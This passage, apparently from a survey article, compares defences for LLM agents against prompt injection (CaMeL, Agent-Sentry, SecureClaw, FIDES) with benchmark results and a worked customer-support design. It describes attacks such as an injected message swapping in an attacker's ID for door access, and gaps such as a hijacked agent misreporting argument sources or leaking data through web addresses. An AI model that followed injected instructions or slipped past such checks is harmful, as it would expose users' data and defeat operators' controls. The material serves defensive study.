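Even when an attacker can't change which tools an agent calls, they can do harm by changing an argument in one of the calls. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, an earlier design that fixes the order of the calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. An injected instruction in the message supplied the attacker's ID instead. The agent made exactly the two calls it had planned but gave the attacker access.

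*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) records where every argument came from. It divides retrieval tools into trusted ones, such as a contacts list, and untrusted ones, such as an inbox. A classifier compares each action with patterns from earlier runs. If the result is unclear, Agent-Sentry checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appear in a list of values from past legitimate runs. A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

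On AgentDojo and a related benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that had succeeded against the unprotected agents and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. At those rates, it suits a support team better than a blanket ban on replies, but it still let through about one in 18 of those injections. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number.

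The agent itself reports where its arguments came from, so a hijacked agent might report a false source. Agent-Sentry partly guards against this by searching untrusted results for the argument's exact value. That check would probably miss a value the agent had reworded or encoded.

Agent-Sentry also evaluates only action tools, which it defines as tools that affect outside services or stored data. If an administrator classed fetch_page as a retrieval tool, Agent-Sentry would not check the call, and data could leak through the web address, as it can under SEAgent's published rules. This is also an inference, drawn from Agent-Sentry's design.

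### SecureClaw: separate controls on effects and raw data

A rule that blocks the final email comes too late if the agent has already copied a secret into shared memory or a message to another agent. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) therefore controls what the agent can learn separately from what it can do.

When the agent reads an invoice, a trusted gateway stores the original and returns a reference number with a short summary. The agent can use these to plan and to propose sending the invoice to an approver. A policy engine then checks the complete request, including the recipient. If the engine approves the request, a separate executor program confirms that it hasn't changed since, retrieves the invoice and sends it. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after the engine's approval, the executor refuses to send the invoice.

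Ma and Schmid count an action as having an effect if it can send information to an outside party, even if it changes nothing. Under this definition, fetch_page needs approval, so the leak that passes SEAgent's rules would have to get past the policy engine. This protection works only if every tool that contacts the outside world goes through the executor.

In their tests with GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 31.48% to 0.64%. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks in teams of agents, the share of attacked scenarios with a leak fell from 93.95% to 3.23%. The share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%.

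A smaller test of 24 attacked scenarios shows why both controls are necessary. When Ma and Schmid removed the executor's checks but kept the reference numbers, no secrets leaked through messages between agents. When they kept the checks but gave the agent the raw data, secrets leaked this way in five of the 24 scenarios. The executor's checks are still needed to stop unauthorised payments, which the reference numbers do not prevent.

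All four attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo used actions that the policy permitted. In three of them, the attacker chose the recipient or other party. Better tracking won't stop such attacks unless the policy is also more precise.

### How taint spreads, and what removes it

Taint spreads because a model's output depends on its whole context. Suppose the assistant answers Maria Lind and then opens a message from a second customer in the same session. Under FIDES's rule for combining readers, only the staff may read anything the model writes after that, so the assistant can't reply to either customer. Reading more data can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it.

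Costa and colleagues measured how much FIDES reduces task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The plain agent reads every tool result directly, while FIDES hides untrusted results in variables.

| Tasks | Plain agent, no policies | Plain agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
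| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Turning on the policies halved the plain agent's average. FIDES recovered about a fifth of the loss (8.1 of 42.4 points). It did worse on travel tasks, though, where the policies allowed most of the tools anyway and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the plain agent grew to 16 points. Both models are old, and current ones may handle variables much better.

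A better model can't recover all of the loss, because some tasks require the agent to do what an untrusted document says. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file, such as a bill, and follow its instructions. The policies blocked most of these tasks, as Costa and colleagues intended. Other losses were avoidable, as in one Slack task where the agent looked up a list of channels it didn't need and the result tainted the rest of its work.

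To get this work done, something has to remove the taint or make an exception to it, and the company then has to trust whatever does so:

| Design | What lifts a restriction | What the company relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Wall | Sanitised information | Whoever removes the identifying details |
| SEAgent | A TRUSTED label or a specific allow rule | Whoever writes the label or approves the path |
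| FIDES | An answer limited to yes or no, or to a short list | A policy that treats so little information as safe |
| Agent-Sentry | A familiar pattern, a known value or the judge's approval | Past runs, the agent's report of its sources and a language model |
| SecureClaw | A short summary for planning | Fixed code that decides which details to keep |

FIDES's method sets the clearest limit on how much information an answer can carry, because a yes-or-no answer holds at most one bit. An attacker who controls the email can make the answer wrong but can't use it to name a new recipient. The limit applies to each answer separately, so if the main model asks 34 yes-or-no questions about a private file, the answers can carry a ten-digit telephone number. A careful policy would therefore also limit the number of questions.

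SecureClaw's summaries release much more, up to eight fields and 512 characters of each text field. The code replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with placeholders, but those rules alone wouldn't remove the words "insulin pump" from Maria Lind's message.

Another approach limits how far taint spreads. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which earlier messages influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages. A reply to the second customer could then be generated without Maria Lind's message or the restriction that came with it.

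A company could combine some of these methods for the parcel enquiry. A separate model reads Maria Lind's email and assigns it one of four categories: late parcel, refund, complaint or other. The main model sees only "late parcel" and calls a tool that takes her ticket number, finds the tracking number in her order and asks the courier. The separate model drafts a reply from her message and the courier's answer, and ordinary code sends it to the address on the ticket. An attacker who writes in could distort the reply to his own enquiry, but he couldn't choose another recipient or reach another customer's order. However, someone has to build the parcel tool and foresee the common enquiries, and a person has to answer every message that falls under "other".
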